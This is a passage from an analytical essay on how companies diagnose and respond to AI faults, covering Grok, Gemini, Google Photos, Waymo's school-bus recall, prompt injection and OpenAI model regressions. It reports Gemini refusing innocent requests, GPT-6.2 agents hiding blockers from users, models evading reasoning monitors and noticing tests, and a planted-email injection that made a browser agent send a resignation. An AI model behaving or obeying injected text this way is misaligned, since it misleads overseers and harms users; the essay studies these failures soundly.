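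xAI restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder (2025), and started publishing its prompts so that anyone could review them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around the existing review process. xAI promised stricter checks on prompt edits and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. The incident shows the downside of a tool that works in minutes, since one employee had changed Grok's answers across X without anyone testing the result.

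Grok's next failure was worse. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI updated the public prompt to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to PolitiFact. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it updated code that ran before the bot's replies. On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the code update.

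Four days later, xAI published its explanation. The update had made the software append old, discarded instructions to Grok's input. Engineers used ablation to find the harmful ones, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code, and blamed three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, so a user who posted hate speech and tagged the bot could get more of it back. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes Musk describing Grok as having been "too compliant to user prompts".

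xAI deleted the old instructions and reorganized the code. It also simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone. This was a proper diagnosis by the standards of most AI incidents, but xAI published no scores from its ablations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the "politically incorrect" line in the public prompt contributed. The timing favours xAI's account, because that line was already in place before the code update and xAI noticed the posts only afterwards. Still, both sets of instructions were active on July 8.

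xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. That is true in the sense that the company could stop the behaviour by deleting text. But none of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and plenty of people could follow an instruction to be engaging and blunt without praising either Nazis or their leader. Some of the fault was presumably in how Grok had learned to respond to such instructions, and deleting them didn't change that. Giving the same lines to another company's model would have been a useful test, but xAI doesn't report having tried it.

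The safeguards from May offered little protection in July. Old instructions had been left in the system, and an unrelated change reactivated them, as happened with Knight Capital's Power Peg function. Reviewing edits to the prompt doesn't catch text that other code adds to it, and users reading the published prompt presumably couldn't see the extra lines either. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), also from July, asked what testing xAI did before updates and whether it had followed a different process in May.

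Within days, "MechaHitler" reappeared when users asked Grok 4, a new version of the model, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found the viral jokes about the July 8 posts. xAI responded by adding an instruction, reproduced in Willison (2025), not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later appended the words "even when asked", probably because the first version had failed when a user explicitly requested a search.

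Grok 4 also sometimes looked up what Musk had said when users asked for its view on a controversial subject. The Decoder notes that the system prompt contained no instruction to do this, and that Grok didn't do it when asked about the best type of mango. Willison's explanation was that the model inferred a link to Musk from the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI added a line requiring Grok to rely on its own analysis, and said that the searches had stopped. If Willison is right, the line suppressed the searches, but the model can still make the inference that led to them.

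### How far a prompt can move a model

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes an experiment that roughly measured what Grok's system prompts could and couldn't change. Reporters put the same 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using different system prompts that xAI had used in 2025.

The prompt changes had large effects on some subjects. Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those on government and the economy, but it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination.

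The test used only 41 questions and concerned political slant more than safety. But it suggests that operators can't assume an instruction that worked on the examples behind a complaint will work equally well elsewhere. The test also shows how quickly operators can change instructions. On July 15, a week after the antisemitic posts, xAI restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers.

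Grok's offensive posts continued into 2026. In November 2025 it claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection against typhus, a common claim in Holocaust denial. Soon afterwards, The Independent found that its answers on the subject were accurate again. French prosecutors added the posts to a criminal investigation of X, according to the OECD's *French Authorities Investigate Grok AI for Holocaust Denial Content on X* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents. In March 2026 X was investigating Grok again, this time over racist and hateful replies to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

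Neither entry gives a technical cause. The later posts show that repairing one set of instructions didn't make Grok safe from similar failures, but they don't prove that the July repair failed. They could have come from new instructions, the model itself or users who had found a way past the filters.

### Gemini's images of people

Google's trouble with Gemini in February 2024 illustrates overcorrection. Earlier image generators had produced violent or sexual pictures and had shown only one kind of person. Google tried to prevent both problems when it added an image generator to its Gemini app. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gives the example of a user who asks for football players and probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

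Varying people's ethnicity makes sense for the football players, but it would give a false picture of the men who signed the US Declaration of Independence. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, acknowledged that the tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range of people. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some innocent requests.

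Google responded by switching off the generation of all images of people three weeks after launch. This also blocked requests that had caused no problems, such as one for a picture of a person walking a dog. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned but gave no date.

Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions added to users' requests, or both, so the case isn't direct evidence about system prompts. But the same mistake is easy to make in a prompt. An operator who adds "show a range of people" has to test it on requests where a range would be wrong, as well as on those that led to the original complaint. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes, better evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail (Michigan Public, 2024).

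### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 Google launched Photos, an app that labels pictures by their contents so that users can search them. That summer Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped applying the label. An executive promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

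Journalists have tested the app twice since then. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words.

The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes a test with 44 images in which Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company prevented Photos from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This restriction was broader than the emergency measure Google introduced in 2015.

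Not knowing the cause doesn't explain why the block lasted. Two former Google employees told the Times that the training images had included too few Black people, and that too few staff had tested the feature before launch. By 2023 the software may well have been able to tell people from gorillas. Google Lens, a related tool, did not name a gorilla but offered photos of other gorillas as visual matches, so it evidently recognized something about the animal. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, suspected that Google and Apple, whose app had a similar gap, were more worried about their reputations than about accuracy.

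As long as the block keeps the app from showing the label, users also can't tell whether it would now be right, and they can't report mistakes to Google. The company could test the recognition internally, but the block gave it little reason to release the result.

It is unclear whether the block still exists in late 2026. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature based on Gemini, and *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints about its accuracy. A failed search for a monkey could now be due to either the old block or poor search.

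Google Photos does seem to have gained other search blocks. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who couldn't search their own photos for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana", though they said the drug was legal where they lived. The classic search without Gemini failed too. "Hemp" brought up the pictures, and searches for beer and alcohol worked normally. The article suggests that a safety filter for chatbot requests was treating a search of someone's private library as a request for risky content. This is a guess based on one user's complaint. If it is right, the filter inconveniences the owner of the photos, who can get around it by changing one word.

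### When a stopgap is good enough

Instructions and filters can still be the right response, as OpenAI's prompt change was for GPT-4o in the hours before the rollback. xAI's instruction to Grok about Musk's opinions was also a reasonable patch, because it addressed one specific behaviour and anyone could check whether Grok was still searching for them.

Margaret Mitchell, who cofounded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told the Times that she had supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". People rarely need an app to find a gorilla, and labelling a person as one is very harmful. Mitchell also pointed out how much scale matters. Google reported in 2020 that users were uploading about 28 billion photos and videos a week, so a mistake affecting one in a billion would happen about 28 times a week.

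This is a strong argument for the block in 2015. A narrower filter, such as one that withheld the label only when the app also detected a human face, would have depended on the same ability that was failing. The argument is weaker for 2023, when recognition had improved and the block had spread to baboons. If a single mistake is unacceptable, no error rate will be low enough to justify lifting the block, so a block meant to last "for a while" has no obvious end.

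An operator can avoid some of this by testing an instruction before relying on it. The test should include the inputs that failed, a broad sample of ordinary work, and cases where the correction shouldn't apply. Testing won't catch everything, as Claude Code's length limit showed, so whoever adds an instruction should also record the reason and set a date for trying the product without it. Otherwise, a later engineer who finds the instruction can't tell whether it is still preventing a serious fault.

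## Updating the model before the cause is known

To remove an unwanted behavior rather than suppress it with an instruction or a filter, a team has to change the model. The team can train the model on new examples, alter a reward signal or rewrite the software that acts on the model's output. If the team hasn't tested its theory of the cause, the update is a guess, and undoing it takes far more work than deleting a line from a prompt.

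Suppose a help desk's model approves refunds it should refuse because the harness has stopped passing it the purchase date. The team, unaware of this, reads 50 bad conversations, notices that most of the customers were angry, and concludes that the model has learned to placate people. It writes 2,000 sample conversations in which the model stays polite and says no, trains on them, runs its usual evaluations, and releases the new version to a few customers before everyone else. The new training makes the model refuse more requests of every kind, so wrongful approvals fall and the team believes its theory was right. The model still can't tell an old purchase from a recent one, and it now turns away some customers with valid claims.

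The team could have tested its theory before training anything. If calm customers with old purchases were also getting refunds, anger wasn't the explanation.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues used the term in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, and argued that consistency between versions can matter as much in practice as the overall error rate. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues found that negative flips also appeared in language models when developers replaced the underlying model with a newer one, even if the task-specific training stayed the same.

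Average accuracy hides negative flips because it records only the difference between the cases gained and the cases lost. Suppose the old help desk model handled 8,000 of 10,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 8,400. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%, but that is consistent with very different updates:

| Cases the update repaired | Cases it broke | Net gain | Share of previously correct cases lost |
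|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |

In the last row, the new model corrects all of the old model's mistakes but makes 1,600 new ones. A customer whose request is among those 1,600 does not benefit from the higher average accuracy. A deployer may also be worse off, because its staff knew where the old model failed and checked those answers by hand.

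To find negative flips, a team has to keep the old model's results and compare the two versions case by case. With language models, it also has to allow for chance. If a model with random sampling turned on answers each question correctly 90% of the time, about 9% of the questions (0.9 × 0.1) will come out right on the first run and wrong on the second, with no update at all. Real models are less erratic than this because they get most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong, but the team should still run the old model twice and count only the flips beyond that baseline as damage from the update.

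A guessed fix is especially likely to cause negative flips if the team builds its training examples only from failures. Those examples show the model what to stop doing, but not which similar cases it should keep handling as before.

### Waymo's school bus fix

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It develops the driving software and owns the cars, so it can update all of them itself. In autumn 2025 it shipped an update to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off, but the violations continued. Waymo had identified a specific cause by then, so the update was better than a blind guess, but it is unclear whether that cause explained all of the failures.

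On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a school bus in Atlanta that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on October 17 because of a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

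Waymo said the bus had blocked a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. But by late October, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had also recorded Waymo cars illegally passing them 12 times since the school year began in August. On October 29 the school district asked the company to pay its outstanding fines and fix the problem.

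Waymo's engineers had been looking into the rising number of incidents that month. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. An older feature keeps the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The other part was a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, which Waymo released on August 20 and deployed widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on to clear the way.

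This illustrates the principle that changing anything changes everything. The courtesy feature had caused no known problems of this kind until engineers changed the predictions it relied on.

On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to ship a hotfix. The company began installing it on November 5. That day, it also told the Austin district that it had made software updates to improve its cars' behaviour around buses. The last cars received the update on November 17.

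Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of November 20, reports 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's message. In one, a car stopped for a student and then drove on while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

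Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought. The most recent occurred on November 14, when some cars had not yet received the update. Waymo contributed to the misunderstanding by giving its assurance on the first day of a 12-day installation.

Waymo kept its cars running during school hours because it believed the update had meaningfully improved their behaviour. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

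A violation on December 1 was harder to explain away because every affected car had received the update two weeks earlier. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the school district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said a bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a full minute before a Waymo car passed it.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company announced it on December 5 and again declined to suspend service around schools. The recall, number 25E084, covered 3,067 vehicles but required no further changes to them, because its remedy was the software that Waymo had finished installing on November 17.

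### Violations the recall may not have covered

The recall report suggests that Waymo's explanation may have been incomplete. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations since August. Waymo's account therefore left out at least seven of Austin's cases. Waymo may not have received tickets for all of them, or may have judged some differently from the district. There may instead have been a second fault that the hotfix wasn't designed to remove.

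The hotfix also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around stopped buses. Bundling the changes made sense if the aim was to protect children quickly. But with several changes made at once, even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that the courtesy feature was the main problem, just as OpenAI couldn't tell which part of its April 2025 update had made ChatGPT sycophantic.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that there were two or three more violations after that.

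The next well-documented failure had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was approaching a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board based on video, says the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, one of the people who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, and nobody crashed.

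In that account, the car stopped and asked for help, then moved because a person gave it the wrong answer. The recall report describes a different fault, and correcting the courtesy feature could not have prevented this one. Waymo could have shown the assistant a better view of the bus, or programmed the car to keep waiting when its own sensors suggested a stop arm, but both would change a different part of the system. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it is examining other incidents in Austin, including one two days later with a bus on a special-needs route.

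The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January according to School Transportation News, or 23 according to Education Week (2026). On March 25, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus while children were boarding. The NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

Waymo handled two other faults more cautiously in 2026. Its cars sometimes drove into standing water on faster roads, and sometimes entered closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy for the flooding fault, and restricted freeway driving while it worked on the construction-zone fault. The difference may be that Waymo had no finished repair for either fault, whereas in November 2025 it believed it had already repaired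 the cars. A company that believes it has fixed a fault may see no reason to pause, even if no one has confirmed that the fix works.

### The November 2026 recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarizes the filing, which states that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA will also assess what caused the later incidents.

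Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

The update may have made incidents less frequent even though the majority came after it. Waymo's cars were on the road with the fault it identified for about two months before the update was complete, and the regulator then had almost a year to collect later incidents. Suppose there had been 20 incidents in ten school weeks before the update and 30 in the 40 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to 0.75.

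Austin's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. In its letter of November 20, the district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week. By mid-January it had counted five more, over about five school weeks excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. At the old rate, one would expect seven or eight violations in that time, but there would still be about a one in four chance of five or fewer. The new violations showed that the problem wasn't gone, but in January neither the district nor Waymo could yet tell from these numbers whether it had become rarer.

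Comparing Waymo with human drivers is similarly difficult. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing school buses between August and late November 2025, and Waymo's 19 violations equal less than 0.3% of that number. That could be better or worse than human drivers, depending on Waymo's share of the traffic near school buses.

### How many clean trials a fix needs

As with OpenAI's replays of its long-running model, a clean record after a fix proves little if the system had few chances to fail. If a fault does not appear in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

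The derivation is short. Call the unknown chance of failure in each trial p. The chance of a clean trial is then 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

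To bound a fault's rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a team needs about 3,000 trials in which the fault never appears. A hundred such trials are still consistent with a rate of 3%, which would be alarming in a car near a school bus. The bound means that if the fault's rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without it would be unlikely. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n.

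A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team needs roughly 4,700 trials to keep it below 1 in 1,000. If the team responds to the failure by updating the model again, it has a new system and must start counting clean trials from zero, which is one reason repeated guesses take so much testing.

The same method works for periods of time. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have expected three violations in two school weeks, with about a 5% chance of none. Two weeks without a violation would thus have been reasonable evidence that something had improved, but poor evidence that the fault had disappeared, since even a rate of one violation a week would produce two such weeks about 14% of the time.

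Waymo's reply to the recall query looks stronger by this measure. There were roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November, excluding the summer holiday. If there were no violations in that time, the upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in Austin in autumn 2025. But violations can go uncited, and the calculation assumes that the cars were meeting as many stopped buses as before. It also wouldn't show that the November 2025 update caused the improvement, because the March violation came four months after that update and Waymo may have changed other things since.

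### Dependent trials and unknown exposure

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a separate chance for the fault to appear. Tests of AI systems often violate this assumption because testers rerun the same case, which is much easier than finding a new one.

Suppose a team runs 30 difficult prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If a given prompt either always triggers the fault or never does, the repeats add no information. The team has then tested only 30 situations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/30, or 10%. Treating the 3,000 runs as independent trials would understate that bound as 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

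Most cases lie between full independence and pure repetition. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per situation and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With 100 repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 59 independent ones and the bound is about 5%. The team usually has to estimate ρ from other data, because a test without failures cannot show how failures cluster.

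Waymo's parking-lot test was limited by both the number of passes and the conditions. If each car had driven past a bus every two minutes for four hours, the two cars would have made 240 passes. Even if every pass had been independent and without a failure, the test could only have put an upper bound of about 1 in 80 on the failure rate. The passes were also far from independent, because they all took place in one parking lot on one day. The test might never have included a car sending a question to a remote assistant during a busy morning pickup.

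On public roads the situations vary much more, but nobody outside the company knows how many there were. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. That number, the exposure, is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate. For example, 10 violations in 10,000 encounters would be a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the cars later met 40,000 buses and passed 20 of them illegally, violations would have doubled while the rate fell to 1 in 2,000.

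Miles driven are a poor proxy for the number of encounters with school buses. A car can cover hundreds of miles at night or during the school holidays without meeting one, and a growing fleet can meet more buses in the same number of weeks. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that 2,000 vehicles used the driving system, while the December recall covered 3,067.

An observer can also miss failures. If cameras or police catch only half of the violations, a clean record over n encounters supports an upper bound of 6/n on the violation rate instead of 3/n. Austin has cameras on all 519 buses, so its count is probably fairly complete. Waymo's statement about citations covers every city where it operates, but a district without cameras would have recorded few violations even if the cars were passing its buses regularly.

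NHTSA marked both Waymo's own incident count and the total as confidential in its November filing, according to Bot Mutiny. Without those counts and the number of encounters before and after November 17, 2025, outsiders can't calculate whether the update reduced the incident rate, or by how much.

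## Keeping a model in service with a known flaw

Waymo kept its cars on the road near schools because it believed it had repaired them. Other organizations release a model, or keep one running, even though they know it has a fault. The promotional profile of Somani attributes such "acceptance of known flaws" to poor diagnosis. But an organization can also accept a flaw whose cause it understands, because no repair exists or because the repair would cost more than the harm.

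Accepting a flaw takes less work at first than any other response, because nobody has to find an earlier version, write an instruction or train anything. An organization can therefore end up accepting a flaw without anyone having decided to.

### Accepting a risk and tolerating a fault

Formal risk acceptance is a written decision by a particular person. It should name the person who owns the risk, set a limit on the harm, add safeguards that keep harm below it, and set a review date.

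Suppose the help desk model still approves some refunds it should refuse, and every attempt to repair it has failed. The head of customer service agrees in writing to keep it running. Software outside the model sends any refund above $100 to an employee, who also checks a random sample of the smaller ones. If more than 2% of the sampled approvals are wrong, the company will turn off automatic refunds. The permission expires on March 1 unless the head of customer service renews it.

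The company could also keep the flawed model in service without ever deciding to. An engineer reports the fault, adding two lines to the prompt doesn't fix it, and the report stays open while everyone moves on to other work. At first the model makes the same mistakes it would have made if the company had formally decided to keep it. But nobody is responsible for noticing if the error rate later doubles or another team lets the model approve $5,000 refunds.

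In this example the company mostly risks its own money. Often, though, the person who accepts a flaw is not the one it will hurt, and then the difference between formally accepting it and merely tolerating it matters more. A formal decision limits the harm to the people exposed and makes someone answerable for it. If the company also tells them about the flaw, they can take precautions or go elsewhere. If the company merely tolerates the flaw, they may learn about it only when it harms them. A formal decision can still fail to protect them, because an owner can set the limit too high or renew the permission every quarter without looking at the figures.

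### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model reads text from an outsider and treats part of it as a command. For example, a recruiter's model that scores CVs might read one containing an instruction to approve the candidate. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security.

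The article's title refers to an older flaw, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the typed text to the database separately, so the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives all its text together and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. Developers can train it to favour the operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

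Two weeks later, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about its own product, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so a successful attack could make the agent forward private emails, send money or delete files.

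OpenAI kept the agent available and set up an ongoing search for its weaknesses. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent. This attacker can test an attack in a simulation and revise it based on how the agent responds. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers don't. In one attack it found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the discovered attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

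This is far more than leaving a fault alone, but OpenAI's post doesn't give the success rate of attacks before or after the update, or the rate that would lead the company to withdraw the agent. OpenAI does test its models for this weakness before release. For example, it measured GPT-5.2's resistance to known attacks, but a model that resists those may still fail against new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still has a section on prompt injection.

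Even a low published rate would be less reassuring than it looks. If an attack works 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but that hardly helps the defender, because an attacker can learn from each failure. Attackers also search for inputs that trigger the flaw, whereas users run into ordinary faults by chance.

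For this reason David C puts more weight on limiting what a successful attack can do. The article recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't move money out of a user's account, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Ordinary software has to enforce the rule because the model can be fooled. Operators should also log the model's tool calls, since repeated failures may mean that an attacker is still refining an attack.

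The rule is sound, but it removes much of the appeal of an agent like the one in Atlas, namely that it can act inside accounts where the user has already logged in. David C accepts this and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI leaves some of the protection against prompt injection to its customers. It advises them to keep its agent logged out of websites when possible, give it specific tasks, and carefully read its requests for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users. Although people can learn to recognize scams, only OpenAI can make its agent harder to fool.

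The objection is mostly right. A user can decide which accounts to expose, and doing so probably helps more than any other precaution. But someone who asks an agent to summarize 40 unread emails can't be expected to check them for hidden commands first, since the point was to avoid reading them. The confirmation step is better, provided the agent doesn't ask so often that people click "yes" by habit.

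Security researchers know why prompt injection happens but not how to fix it, so better diagnosis would do little to help. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it had neither an explanation nor a fix for a known flaw in the model.

### Regressions that OpenAI disclosed at release

o3 was a reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that tests for hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, about double the 16% of its predecessor, o1. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said that more research was needed to understand why.

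The card also reported accuracy, which rose from 47% to 59%. If both scores are shares of all the questions, they can be combined to show what changed:

| Per 100 questions | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 47 | 59 |
| False answers | 16 | 33 |
| No answer | 37 | 8 |
| Share of given answers that were false | 25% | 36% |

o3 answered 29 more questions than o1, and the net result was 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. So OpenAI's observation explains part of the increase but not all of it, because the answers o3 gave were also less reliable. Whether this is an acceptable trade depends on the user. A researcher who checks every claim might prefer the model that knows more, while someone who copies answers straight into a biography would be better off with the one that more often declines to answer.

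False statements remained a problem in late 2026. In *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports that developers who tried GPT-6.2 complained of more hallucinations, despite its strong benchmark results. Launch-day complaints are weak evidence of how often a model hallucinates. OpenAI's own measurements are hard to compare with those for o3, because the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers cases that users had flagged. These cases are useful for checking whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but they are harder than everyday use by design.

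OpenAI disclosed another regression with GPT-5.2 Instant, which did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), though it still did better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI found that some of the errors came from the automatic grader, but the rest seemed to be a real decline on some requests for help with illicit activities. The company promised to investigate the decline "for future updates" but set no deadline.

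OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in its system card.

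Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from five regional offices, but one file is missing, so the agent reports the total for the other four. If the agent mentions the missing file, its work is incomplete, but the manager can fix that in a minute. If it doesn't mention the file, the manager may take a wrong figure into a board meeting. An omission like this is worse than many larger errors because it removes the information a person would need to catch it.

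OpenAI says the instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions. They are a useful safeguard, but a model may not always follow instructions. They also apply only to Codex, so a deployer that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own harness would have to write and test similar ones itself. An independent check would be safer. In the sales example, a few lines of ordinary code could count the files and block any total based on only four.

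OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier, partly over dishonest reports. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra was not necessarily inconsistent with that decision, because the cancelled model had also overstepped its tasks. OpenAI also didn't accept every regression it found in GPT-6.2. After noticing that both models had become easier to jailbreak, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

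The case for accepting the omissions is weaker if the model is also harder to monitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that a similar alignment score now means OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming less trustworthy while the models take on harder work. This is a judgement about a trend, and the same monitors could still catch some kinds of sabotage. But monitoring is one of the main safeguards that make it reasonable to accept a flaw, so a company should accept less when monitoring gets worse.

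At the launch of the new models, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, admitted to a milder shortcoming. He said there was more work to do on making them "nice to work with" and that this would be a priority for upcoming releases (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

OpenAI's disclosures mostly reached people who read system cards. New York City put its warning on the page where people used the product, but it still did not reach many of the people at risk.

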